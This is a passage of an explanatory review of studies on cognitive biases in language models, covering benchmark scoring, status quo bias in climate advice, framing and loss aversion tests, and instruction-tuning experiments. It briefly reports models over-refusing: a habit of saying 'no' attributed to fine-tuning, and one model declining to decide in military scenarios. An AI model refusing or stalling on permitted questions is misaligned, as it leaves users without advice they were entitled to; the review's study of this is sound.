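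Kraishan took five pairs of prompts for each of six biases from the benchmark of Malberg and colleagues, with each pair about one scenario. The seven models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team. Kraishan ran some of them under several limits on thinking length, which made 19 settings in all. In each setting, Kraishan ran 65 prompts ten times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 12,350 calls. The analysis covered 17 of the settings.

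The table compares the average scores. The two formulas divide by different amounts, so the signs are more comparable than the sizes.

| Bias | Malberg and colleagues | Kraishan | 95% interval | Kraishan's classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.39 | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 | Human direction |
| Framing | +0.41 | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | Reversed |
| Loss aversion | +0.33 | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 | Leans the opposite way |
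| Confirmation | +0.15 | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | Leans the opposite way |
| Escalation of commitment | +0.07 | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | Leans the opposite way |
| Availability | +0.11 | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 | Absent |

In all seven models, anchoring was positive, and framing, loss aversion, confirmation and escalation were negative. Kraishan suggests that heavy post-training may have pushed the models past neutrality, but does not claim to know which difference between the two studies made their results conflict.

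The change of models does not explain the different framing results very convincingly. All 20 models in the earlier study leaned in the human direction, and DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, only four months after the newest of them. A rapid change in training could have reversed the effect in four companies' models at about that time, but neither study contains other evidence of such a change.

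Repeated sampling can change the size of a score much more easily than its sign. Suppose a model chooses option 5 with a probability of 55 percent and option 2 otherwise, and the treatment lowers that probability to 45 percent. The model's answer at a temperature of zero falls from 5 to 2, while its average over many runs at a temperature of 1 falls only from 3.65 to 3.35. Both methods show a fall, but the single answer exaggerates it. The earlier study also had 1,000 tests per bias, so random errors in single answers would largely have cancelled out.

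### Five questions per bias

A more serious possibility is that the results depend on which items happened to be chosen. Kraishan has 85 results for each bias, one for every combination of 17 settings and five items, but these results are not independent. If one loss aversion item offers an unusually attractive gamble, it will affect all 17 settings similarly. Kraishan therefore averages each item's results across settings, then tests whether the five averages differ from zero.

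The choice makes a large difference to the test statistic. The first column of figures below shows the statistic when the 85 results are wrongly treated as independent, calculated from the standardised effects in the study. The second shows the statistic calculated from the five item averages. The threshold for statistical significance is about 2.0 in either direction with 85 independent results and about 2.8 with five, before any correction for testing six biases.

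| Bias | 85 results treated as independent | Five item averages |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 17.4 | 5.02 |
| Framing | −21.7 | −7.57 |
| Loss aversion | −8.1 | −1.91 |
| Escalation of commitment | −6.3 | −2.79 |
| Confirmation | −6.0 | −2.38 |
| Availability | −3.9 | −1.71 |

All six biases would be highly significant under the first method, but only anchoring and framing remain significant under the second after the correction. An unlucky draw of five items could therefore explain the negative score for any one of the other four biases. It is a poor explanation for the framing result because the framing items agreed closely.

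By the same reasoning, the other batteries are smaller than they look. The 2.8 million answers in *The Bias is in the Details* come from 20 to 40 separately written templates per bias. Malberg and colleagues use 200 scenarios per bias, but only one template pair. This is good evidence of how a template works across management settings, but a different test of loss aversion might give a different result, however many industries the first test covered.

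### What the loss aversion questions ask

The loss aversion template offers a certain gain of some amount *a* or an even chance of winning *λa* and losing *a*, where *λ* sets the size of the prize. Malberg and colleagues require *λ* to be above 2 and state that the gamble has the higher expected value. But its expected value is

½ × *λa* − ½ × *a* = (*λ* − 1)*a* / 2

and this exceeds *a* only if *λ* is above 3. Below that, a model that simply calculates expected values will take the certain gain, and the test will count it as loss averse. The table shows this for a certain gain of $100.

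| *λ* | Gamble | Expected value | Choice by expected value | Result on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Win $250 or lose $100 | $75 | Certain $100 | Human direction |
| 3 | Win $300 or lose $100 | $100 | Either | Depends on the tie |
| 4 | Win $400 or lose $100 | $150 | Gamble | Reversed |

A respondent that chooses by expected value would therefore score as reversed on some items and human-like on others, even though it weighs losses and gains equally. The template also offers a guaranteed gain, which someone who weighs losses and gains equally may still choose because they dislike risk.

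Kraishan suggests that the models' loss aversion scores may reflect this kind of calculation. The published statistics are consistent with items falling on different sides of the threshold. If four items averaged about −0.9 and a fifth scored about +0.65, the mean would be −0.59 and the test statistic −1.90, almost exactly the reported values. This would also explain why one side of the interval stretches so far toward zero. Other sets of scores could produce similar figures, but one item probably differed sharply from the rest.

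Researchers also disagree about which choice to call biased. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), which adapts some of its scenarios from the same benchmark, treats accepting a gamble with a positive expected value as the unbiased response. A model that always followed expected value would pass that test but could be labeled reversed under the paired score.

The absolute score is also misleading for these items. The control and treatment prompts contain the same two options in opposite positions, and a model counts as loss-averse if it prefers the certain gain in both. Because the positions change, a steady preference for either option produces a large difference between the two answers, while a model that always picked the first option listed would score zero. A large absolute score on this test therefore suggests that the model's preference does not depend on option order, whereas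 Kraishan interprets it as sensitivity to an irrelevant feature.

### What the framing questions ask

Expected value cannot explain the framing result, because the framing items contain no gamble. They give the model a percentage and ask for a rating on a seven-point scale. The control describes the percentage positively (for example, 90 percent of customers stayed), and the treatment describes the same fact negatively (10 percent left). Anyone who converts one figure into the other should give the same rating both times and score zero for bias.

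This is also a different effect from the one in the disease problem, where the description changes people's willingness to take a risk. People usually rate something higher when the description is positive. A score of −0.336 on this scale means that the models rated it two points lower, for instance by giving a 3 to the firm that kept 90 percent of its customers and a 5 to the firm that lost 10 percent. A model trained to resist framing might show no effect, but it is hard to see why training would reverse the effect by this much.

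### The order of subtraction

A simpler explanation may be that the two scoring formulas subtract in opposite orders. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer, and Kraishan does the reverse. Both then multiply by *k*, which Kraishan describes as the benchmark's own direction parameter. A value of *k* that makes a human-like shift positive in the first formula therefore makes it negative in the second.

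Suppose a model rates the positive description at 5 and the negative one at 3, as people might. With *k* at +1, the original formula gives (5 − 3) / 5 = +0.40, and the new one gives (3 − 5) / 6 = −0.33. These are close to the two studies' averages for framing, +0.41 and −0.336. Their averages for confirmation and escalation are also nearly equal in size and opposite in sign.

Anchoring could be an exception even if *k* was carried over unchanged. A simple subtraction cannot identify the direction of the human bias unless it is clear whether the anchor is higher or lower than the model's unprompted answer. The anchoring test presumably uses the benchmark's longer formula, which measures each answer's distance from a reference value, in this case the anchor. A positive *k* from that formula would still give a positive score in the new formula whenever the anchor was high.

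None of this proves a mistake. Kraishan writes that positive scores always mean the human direction, which would be true if the study adjusted *k* for the new order of subtraction. Real reversals also occur elsewhere, as in Zhang and Ma's results on sunk costs. Kraishan's released analysis code should show whether the study adjusted *k*. If it did not, the negative framing score means that the models rated the positive descriptions higher, as people ordinarily do. Until someone checks the code, the framing result is weak evidence that newer models reverse human biases, even though it is statistically significant.

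### Longer thinking

Kraishan mainly wanted to find out whether reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer, become less biased as they think longer. People are often said to correct their intuitive errors by thinking carefully, and extra thinking improves models' results in mathematics and programming. The study limited thinking to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens and recorded how many tokens the models used. The amount of thinking did not closely follow these limits.

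| Limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within the thinking limits but used far fewer tokens than the larger ones allowed. The service that relayed the requests converted GPT-5.1's limit into a general effort level, and all three positive limits produced the same amount of thinking. An experimenter who recorded only the requested limits would have mistaken these for three different levels of thinking. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 could not turn their thinking off, and they exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79 and 52 percent of calls, respectively.

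Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model used. The absolute bias score did not reliably fall with more thinking in any of the four models. Reasoning models had slightly higher absolute bias scores than versions that answered without thinking in all four families, by 0.031 on average, but the interval (−0.010 to +0.074) includes zero. For Claude and GPT-5.1, this comparison used the same model with thinking on and off. For DeepSeek and Qwen, it used a related model, which may differ in other ways.

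The absolute score makes this result harder to interpret because it rises on the loss aversion items when a model becomes more consistent. If thinking raised the score on those five items from 0.5 to 0.9 and changed nothing else, the average over all 30 items would rise by 0.067, about twice the observed difference. The signed scores for Claude and GPT-5.1 also became slightly more negative with more thinking. Kraishan reads this as a move further from the human pattern, but if the signs are reversed, the models moved closer to it.

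Reasoning did appear to help with framing in *The Bias is in the Details*. Qwen 2.5 14B gave biased answers to 63.5 percent of the framing questions, compared with 17.4 percent for a Qwen model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The study found no comparable improvement on the other biases. In its example of a framing question, a model can find the better option by converting a mortality rate into a success rate. The framing items Kraishan used require only a judgment of how good a single figure is, so arithmetic does not produce an answer.

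## Tests of the same bias in different subject areas

The large test batteries draw mostly on stories about management, so they don't show whether a bias found there would also appear in questions about medicine or public policy. Testing this requires changing only the subject while keeping the bias, the models and the form of the question the same. A few studies come close, and in them the same bias grew, vanished or reversed from one story to the next, although the stories usually differed in more than their subject.

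### Existing and new climate policies

Suppose a political staffer asks a chatbot whether to make wind turbines pause while birds migrate, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 percent. The chatbot advises against it. But if the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it. This example comes from *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo.

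ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) tested six chatbots on dilemmas about four topics: animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality. Combining the topics with three roles for the user and two phrasings gave 24 base scenarios. The researchers varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 percent in steps of one, and worded each resulting dilemma once with a new policy and once with an existing one. That made 4,800 prompts and, across the six chatbots, 28,800 replies. A separate model sorted the replies into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

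The chatbots advised going ahead about 70 percent of the time when the policy already existed and about 34 percent when it was new. If their advice had depended only on each policy's costs and benefits, the two figures would have been equal. Because every policy appeared in both forms, preferences for particular policies cannot explain the gap of 36 percentage points. Only 6.2 percent of the variation depended on which chatbot was answering, and two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the bias persists across models, but weaker evidence that it persists across subjects, because the 24 scenarios cover only four topics, all climate trade-offs, and an average over the four could hide large differences between them.

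The turbine example also has a weakness, because one version asks whether to introduce the pause and the other asks whether to repeal it. A chatbot that tends to answer "no" would reject the pause in the first version and keep it in the second, whatever was already in place. Models do seem to have this tendency. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A typical model says no both when asked whether to leave the call and help and when asked whether to stay on the call instead of helping.

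How much this matters depends on how the other scenarios were worded. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes the question as whether to proceed with a plan, for both existing and new plans. With that wording, a habit of saying "no" would lower both percentages, so it could not by itself favour existing plans. If some scenarios asked about repeal instead, the habit may account for part of the gap.

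There are also sensible reasons to treat the two versions differently. A policy already in force has usually passed some review, and people may have made plans that depend on it. The trade-off was the same size in both versions, but the word "existing" still implies some of this.

### Why the odds ratio is 7.5

Wynes and colleagues reported that the odds of a recommendation to go ahead were 7.5 times higher for existing policies. Odds are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Probabilities of 70 and 34 percent give odds of 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33 and 0.34 / 0.66 = 0.52, and the ratio of these is about 4.5, well below the reported figure.

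Some press coverage treated 7.5 as a ratio of probabilities. The subheading of *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) describes models as "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course. That is impossible with these figures, since 7.5 times 34 percent is more than 100 percent. The chatbots were about twice as likely to advise going ahead with an existing policy.

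The difference between 4.5 and 7.5 probably comes from the statistical model. Researchers usually estimate an odds ratio with a regression that accounts for other influences on the answer, such as the topic and the size of the trade-off. *Making apples from oranges* (Daniel, Zhang and Farewell, 2020) explains why an odds ratio adjusted in this way is generally larger than one calculated from the overall rates, even in a perfectly randomised experiment. An invented example with two equally common sizes of trade-off shows how this could happen here.

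| Trade-off | Proceed if new | Proceed if existing | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 56.5% | 90.7% | 7.5 |
| Large | 11.5% | 49.4% | 7.5 |
| Both together | 34% | 70% | 4.5 |

At each size, an existing policy has 7.5 times the odds of a new one. Calculating the ratio from averaged probabilities gives only 4.5, because odds rise steeply as a probability approaches 100 percent and averaging pulls the probabilities away from the extremes. The gap can be much larger. In an example by Daniel and colleagues, a treatment multiplies every individual's odds by 10, but the ratio calculated from the group averages is about 1.6.

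The trade-offs in the climate study ran from 1 to 100 percent, so the chance of a "proceed" answer probably varied a good deal between prompts, and such variation makes the two ratios differ. Leaving the unclear replies out of the regression would also have raised the ratio. So 4.5 and 7.5 could both be correct answers to slightly different questions. The difference of 36 percentage points is easier to interpret and can be compared with results from other studies that subtract one share of choices from another.

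### Recipes, heating and cars

Wynes and colleagues also asked chatbots for everyday advice. About 40 percent of the recipes the chatbots suggested were vegetarian or vegan, and 21 percent of their home heating recommendations were heat pumps. The researchers saw no strong sign of status quo bias in either. These results don't establish that the bias affects policy advice but not everyday advice.

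However, the two kinds of question had different designs. ScholarPeer describes the policy dilemmas as the controlled part of the study, in which only the framing could vary. The 40 percent figure for recipes has no matching figure for users who already ate vegetarian food habitually, so it is unclear whether an existing habit would have changed the advice. Status quo bias may be absent from advice about food and heating, or the questions may have been unable to detect it.

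The questions about cars came closer to a controlled comparison. When the invented user's previous car was electric, the chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to recommend another electric one, a result the researchers call tentative. But a human adviser would also consider the previous car, because someone who has owned an electric car probably has a charger at home and has shown that the car suits them.

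Chatbots also recommended electric cars more often to users who said they were in Norway than to users in Canada, but in both countries the rate was lower than the rate at which people buy them. Wynes concludes that the models' recommendations reflect a slower pace of change than is needed. The low rate fits a preference for the older cars already on the road, but not a preference for whatever is currently popular. Electric cars make up a very large share of new sales in Norway, so a chatbot that always recommended the most popular kind of new car would recommend them there more often than people buy them.

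Whether a preference for the status quo is a fault also depends on the subject. Wynes suggests that it might be very good for AI to favour the status quo in areas such as proven medical advice. The same preference could then be sound judgment in medicine but a bias in climate policy.

### Status quo bias outside climate policy

Models also favored the status quo when dividing a road safety budget, in an experiment from *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) based on human research by Samuelson and Zeckhauser. Each of 24 simulated respondents chose four times among four ways of splitting money between highway safety and car safety, with a different split described as the current budget each time. The analysis also accounted for each option's distance from the current budget, which helps distinguish a preference for no change from a preference for small changes. All of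 the models showed considerable bias, though GPT-4o showed less.

These two results agree with each other but conflict with the average of −0.42 that Malberg and colleagues found in management scenarios, where most models preferred the new option. The difference in subject is one possible explanation. Writers on public policy often advise caution, while business writers tend to praise change, and the models may have learned both attitudes. But the studies also used different models and different questions, and the climate prompts attached an explicit cost to each policy. Any of these differences could also explain the reversal. A better test would keep the wording of the climate prompts and replace the policy with a company's choice of supplier or software.

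### Business versions of the classic tests

*A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, by Chen, Kirshner and colleagues, compared subjects within one study by testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases with a standard version of each question and two business versions. One business version was about inventory or procurement, and the other about another part of operations, such as pricing, staffing or production. The researchers asked each question 30 times at a temperature of 1. The models date from June 2023, so the results are now useful mainly as a test of whether biases persist across subjects. *AI Thinks Like Us*, a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS, describes the biases as "rather stable across different business situations".

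The clearest support for this comes from tests of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. People who try to write a random series of coin tosses usually switch between heads and tails too often. Chen and colleagues asked the models for random series of 50 coin tosses, 50 decisions about extra stock and 50 decisions about putting a product on sale. They then measured the correlation between consecutive items in each series, which should be close to zero and is negative when the series switches too often. The percentages in the table show how often a series with that correlation would switch if both outcomes were equally common, compared with 50% for a fair coin.

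| Series | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | −0.11 (55%) | −0.34 (67%) |
| Extra stock | −0.18 (59%) | −0.42 (71%) |
| Sale days | −0.14 (57%) | −0.39 (70%) |

All six correlations were significantly below zero. The subject made little difference, and the newer model switched more often than the older one in every version. But the three tasks were nearly identical, since each asked for 50 ones and zeros. Changing the task seems to matter more than changing the subject. When Bini and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the next toss of a fair coin, it never gave the human-like answer. It apparently could treat tosses as independent when answering a question about them, but not when generating a sequence.

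In one of the tests, the absence of a bias also persisted across subjects. People asked how many ways a bus can stop at exactly *r* of ten stations give lower estimates as *r* rises, because patterns with many stops are harder to imagine. The correct answer is 45 for both two and eight stops, because choosing eight stations to stop at means choosing two to pass. Both models' median answers were correct in every version, for buses, suppliers and delivery trucks. GPT-3.5 made more mistakes with five stops, where the answer is 252, but unlike people, it did about equally well with two and eight. A model that recognises the formula doesn't need to imagine the patterns, so changing the story makes little difference.

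The conjunction fallacy was less stable. In the standard version, the models ranked eight statements about Linda from most to least likely. One business version described a factory with a reputation for sustainability that might specialise in acid-washed denim, and the other described an eco-friendly shirt that might come from a fast fashion retailer. Both models often ranked the combined statement too high, but the rate differed significantly between the three stories. GPT-3.5's rate for the factory story was not significantly above one in three, which Chen and colleagues took as chance.

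That threshold may be too low. Among the combined statement and its two parts, a random ranking puts the combined statement last one time in three. Any other order breaks the rule of probability, so chance would produce an error two times in three. One in three would be right only if the researchers counted just the rankings that placed the combined statement between its parts. The choice of threshold doesn't affect the differences between the stories, which are the better evidence about subject matter.

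### What else changed in the business versions

A retold problem tests the effect of subject only if the underlying problem stays the same. Several of the business versions changed it.

| Test | Standard version | Business version | Unintended change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | A disease affects 1 in 1,000 people and the test has a 5% false positive rate | 1 in 1,000 phones is defective, and 5% of returned phones are not damaged | The correct answer rises from about 2% to 95% |
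| Weighting of probabilities | Paying to remove one bullet from a gun that holds four, or one that holds one | Paying to make one of two essential suppliers more punctual | One improvement now helps more than the other |
| Risk aversion | Two lotteries with prizes | Two plans for staffing an emergency room | Gains become costs, and a change meant to favour the riskier option makes it worse |
| Gains and losses | $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, then the same amounts as losses | A choice between the current supplier and a new one | The current supplier is the safe option for gains and the gamble for losses |
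| Framing | Two health programmes described in two ways | Two responses to a strike described in two ways | The two descriptions involve different responses |

In the disease problem, out of every 1,000 people, about one tests positive because they are ill and about 50 test positive although they are healthy, so a positive result means roughly a 2 percent chance of illness. In the phone problem, 5 percent of the phones that customers return are undamaged, so a returned phone has a 95 percent chance of being damaged, and the overall defect rate is irrelevant. A model that answered 2 percent for the phones would be repeating the method for the disease problem, but a researcher who expected the two answers to match would score it as correct.

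The supplier problem about gains and losses mixes a preference for the status quo with an attitude to risk. The current supplier is the certain option in the gains version and the gamble in the losses version, so a model that preferred its current supplier would make the same choices people usually make, even if it had no attitude to risk. In the factory expansion problem, keeping the current arrangement means taking the certain option in the gains version and probably in the losses version too, where that option is minor repairs. A status quo bias of the same strength would therefore produce the human pattern in the supplier problem and hide it in the factory problem.

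These changes mean that a different answer in a business version may result from a change in the problem itself, and that the same answer is not always a sign of consistent judgment. They do not undermine the results on random series or bus stops, where the versions match.

### Gains and losses in seven scenarios

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, tested one effect in several settings, which is closer to what a comparison of subjects requires. The study covered GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended thinking, and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Payne wrote new scenarios so that the models could not have met them in training. Each scenario had one version about gains and one about losses, and offered three options with the same expected value:

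- 0.5 points for certain
- an even chance of 1 point
- a one-in-four chance of 2 points

Each model answered each version 25 times. Payne scored the safe option 0, the middle one 1 and the riskiest 2, then subtracted the average score for gains from the average for losses. A positive difference means the model took more risk when facing losses, as people tend to. The table averages the five models' scores.

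| Scenario | Average difference | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.67 | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | +0.43 | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.32 | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.19 | −0.16 to +0.45 |
| Business merger | −0.03 | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Trade route dispute | −0.04 | −0.36 to +0.08 |
| Career change | −0.51 | −0.60 to −0.37 |

The effect reversed in all five models when the decision was about a career. The models took the safe option, applying for a job, 87 percent of the time in the version about losses and 42 percent in the version about gains. They showed almost no effect when the decision was about a merger. The differences between scenarios were generally larger than the differences between models, so the choice of model alone would have been a poor predictor of the result.

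In Payne's tests, the largest framing effect by far came from a sports match, and the three civilian scenarios average +0.38, compared with +0.24 for the three geopolitical ones in English. These figures don't support the abstract's conclusion that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones. Payne's discussion is more accurate, since it groups the explicitly military scenarios with the sporting one. The two military crises produced moderate effects in the same direction as in humans, but the trade dispute, which Payne also classed as geopolitical, did not.

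The sporting result is not a clean test of framing either, because its two versions describe different situations. In the gains version, the match is tied with two minutes left. In the losses version, the team is trailing by 15 points. When the scores are level, any lead wins the championship, so a certain half-point advantage is better than a gamble. When a team is 15 points behind, keeping the deficit from growing by half a point is useless, and most coaches would choose an all-out attack. The options have the same expected number of points, but they are not equally useful to a team that wants to win. The models chose the safe option 89 percent of the time when level and the riskiest one 86 percent of the time when behind, which looks more like good judgment than bias.

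The French version of the border dispute shows roughly how much a result can vary within the same subject. Translation reduced the average effect from 0.43 to 0.19 and reversed it in Gemini 1.5 Pro. The English border dispute and the maritime crisis differed by only 0.11. With one story per subject, we can't tell how much of the gap between careers and mergers comes from the subjects rather than the particular stories.

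Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the decisions in mathematical notation, without any story, and the framing effect disappeared. Payne concludes that the bias is embedded in the language of the scenarios. The models' written reasons are consistent with this, because models that calculated expected values were not clearly less affected by framing. However, removing the story also removes any legitimate reason to treat gains and losses differently, such as being 15 points behind. The test therefore shows that the stories matter, but not how much of the effect comes from their relevant content and how much from their irrelevant phrasing.

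A model's biases could vary between subject areas and still resemble people's. Payne cites research by Hermanns and Kokot in seven European countries, where people were more averse to risk in scenarios about health than in equivalent ones about bombs. Researchers would need to give people the same seven scenarios as the models to learn whether a model's framing effect varies as people's does. A model that reversed on the career question could be making the choice people usually make.

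### Studies of a single field

Other researchers have tested models in one professional field at a time. In the radiology study reported by the Radiological Society of North America, biased wording lowered accuracy on exam questions. Keshavarz and colleagues (2026) examined 11 biases in 48 models making investment decisions, and Takenami and colleagues (2025) studied price negotiation. The PROBE-SWE benchmark (2026) uses software engineering dilemmas, and a 2026 article in *Behavioral Sciences* is about legal judgment.

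Such studies can show that a bias occurs in a field, which a hospital or an investment firm may need to know. But they can't show that one field produces more bias than another, because the studies differ in more than their field. Bias on a radiology exam question is measured as lost accuracy, while bias in a price negotiation, which has no correct answer, is measured as money conceded. The studies also use different models and biasing cues of different strengths. An exam question that quotes a confident colleague will probably produce a larger shift than an investment question that mentions last year's share price in passing, because the colleague's opinion is the stronger cue in either field.

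Payne's results show how misleading such a comparison could be. Suppose one researcher had studied only sport and another only careers, each with one scenario and the same five models. The first would have found a very large framing effect in the same direction as in humans, and the second a consistent reversal. Both results would have been statistically significant in every model, but neither researcher would have learned much about civilian decisions in general.

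A fair comparison needs several questions from each field as well as the same models and the same form of question. If the true bias score varies from question to question with a standard deviation of *q*, and a study uses *J* questions in each of two fields, the standard error of the difference between the fields is at least

*SE* = *q* × √(2/*J*)

With *q* at 0.30, one question per field gives a standard error of 0.42, and five questions give 0.19. Both are too large to detect a real difference of 0.20 between medicine and finance. About 36 questions per field would reduce the standard error to 0.07, which is small enough to detect that difference. More runs or more models would not reduce these standard errors, because every model answers the same questions.

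### How much the model knows

A bias might vary by subject partly because training data covers some subjects better than others. The evidence for this explanation is strongest for anchoring. In the model Bose tested, the anchor had no effect on answers about known facts, but answers about invented quantities were almost the same as the anchor. A model trained on a lot of medical text may therefore resist anchors on common drug doses but follow them closely when valuing a private company.

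If this explanation is right, the subject area only roughly predicts how much an anchor will affect a model's estimate. A model will know normal body temperature but not how long patients stay at a particular hospital, so an anchor should affect the second estimate much more than the first, although both are medical. A researcher could check this by asking each question several times without an anchor and measuring how much the answers vary. If medical and financial questions with equally variable answers showed the same anchoring, the subject would have no effect of its own.

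Knowledge explains the other results in this area less well. The climate prompts stated the size of each trade-off, and Payne's scenarios gave the probabilities and payoffs, so the models did not have to estimate them. The models may still have drawn on other knowledge, such as how often governments regret repealing a policy or what a losing team should do. Such knowledge helps to decide what is reasonable in a situation, so a difference that comes from it may not be a bias.

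### What post-training teaches about sensitive topics

Post-training could also make a bias depend on the subject, by teaching models to be careful about politics, violence or health but not about recipes. The 404 Media article supports part of this idea, since it attributes the tendency to say "no" to fine-tuning for "good" behaviour. A model that had learned to avoid endorsing political change would favour existing policies without a general preference for the status quo. The small differences between chatbots in the climate study fit this explanation, because developers train their models to be cautious in similar ways, but they fit equally well with a habit that all the models learned from similar pretraining text.

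The models showed no strong bias on recipes and heating, which would fit this explanation if those questions had been controlled pairs. The road safety budget fits less well, because the models still preferred the present split of money between highways and cars, even though that subject is not very sensitive.

In the English version of Payne's maritime crisis, the models chose to escalate once in about 240 decisions, and in the border dispute they never did. None of them ever chose the riskiest option in the merger either. If caution came mainly from training on sensitive topics, the models should have avoided the riskiest option more in the military crises than in the merger, which is unlikely to trigger safety training. A general preference for moderate options would explain all three results.

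The selection of models weakens this check. Payne left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because its safeguards often made it refuse to decide in the military scenarios. Models with the strongest training on a sensitive subject are the most likely to refuse, so a comparison of subjects can leave out the models that such training would have affected most. The results need a separate column for refusals, because otherwise a subject in which half the models decline to answer may look like one in which the remaining models are unbiased.

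### Published accounts of human behaviour

A third possibility is that models follow what they have read about how people choose in a given situation. Yechiam and Tarabeih found that ChatGPT showed little loss aversion on its own, weighing losses only about 9 percent more heavily than gains. The models they tested showed more loss aversion after reading research that reported more of it. ChatGPT accepted 51 percent more bets after reading the review that reported the least loss aversion than after reading one that reported much more.

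Loss aversion was about equal whether the study in the prompt had more than 10,000 participants or fewer than 50. The study's influence weakened but did not disappear when following the human pattern meant losing money on average.

These experiments put the research in the prompt, so they do not show that a model recalls the findings for each field without help. If it does, its loss aversion could be strong in investment, where articles about loss-averse investors are common, and weak in a field where nobody has written about the effect. This difference could appear even when the model knew the relevant quantities and had no special training on the topic. A researcher could look for it by inventing a profession, describing its members as loss-averse in only one of two sets of prompts, and giving the model the same bets in both.

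## Experiments that change a model's training, reasoning or assigned role

Comparing answers to different questions can show where a bias appears, but not what caused it. To find causes, researchers have retrained models on other data, altered their internal activity or told them to answer as someone else. The cause matters because a bias from pretraining should recur in every system built on the same base model, while a bias from post-training could change with the next update.

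### Before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that teaches a model from example requests and answers. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found that three biases were stronger in instruction-tuned models such as Flan-T5, Mistral-Instruct and GPT-4. The decoy effect is a change in preference between two options when a third, inferior one is added. The certainty effect is a preference for a guaranteed outcome over an uncertain one of higher value. Belief bias, which Lampinen and colleagues also studied, is the tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions sound true. The T5 and Mistral comparisons are more informative than the GPT comparison because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 in much more than its tuning.

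A later study, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, found a less uniform pattern. It compared Google's T5 with OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after tuning. A positive score means the model's bias is in the same direction as the human one.

| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
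| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Two of OLMo's biases went from about zero to the opposite direction, which the study describes as a decrease. All six bias scores moved further from zero after tuning, but this may only mean that the untuned models could barely answer questions. On MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, untuned OLMo scored 28.6 percent and untuned T5 scored 23.0 percent, about what guessing would give. A model that answers at random scores zero on any bias, so the untuned models' low bias scores don't show that tuning created the biases.

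### Swapping the instruction data

The same study then tested whether a model's biases follow its pretraining or its instruction data. The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose original instruction data is public. OLMo's data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations. T5's data, Flan, consists of single questions and answers from more than 1,000 language tasks.
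2. They tuned each base model on its own data and, separately, on the other model's data, which made four combinations.
3. They repeated each combination with three random seeds. A seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the parameters that tuning adds.
4. They gave the resulting 12 models tests of 32 biases, 30 of them from the battery of Malberg and colleagues, and treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space.
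5. They measured whether models with the same base lay closer together than models with the same instruction data.

To save computing time, the researchers trained a limited set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

Their main measure was the silhouette score. For each model, let *a* be its average distance from the others in its group and *b* its average distance from the models in the other group. The score is

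silhouette = (*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*)

averaged over all the models. It is 1 for perfectly separate groups and about 0 for groups that overlap completely.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

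The bias patterns followed the base model more than the instruction data. With average scores for each bias, only the grouping by base model was statistically significant, and models with different bases were only 12 percent further apart than models with the same base. With scores for individual scenarios, both groupings were significant, so the instruction data had some influence too. The silhouette score, which measures how well groups separate, was 0.066 for the base model and 0.034 for the instruction data.

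The average scores for individual biases show both influences.

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

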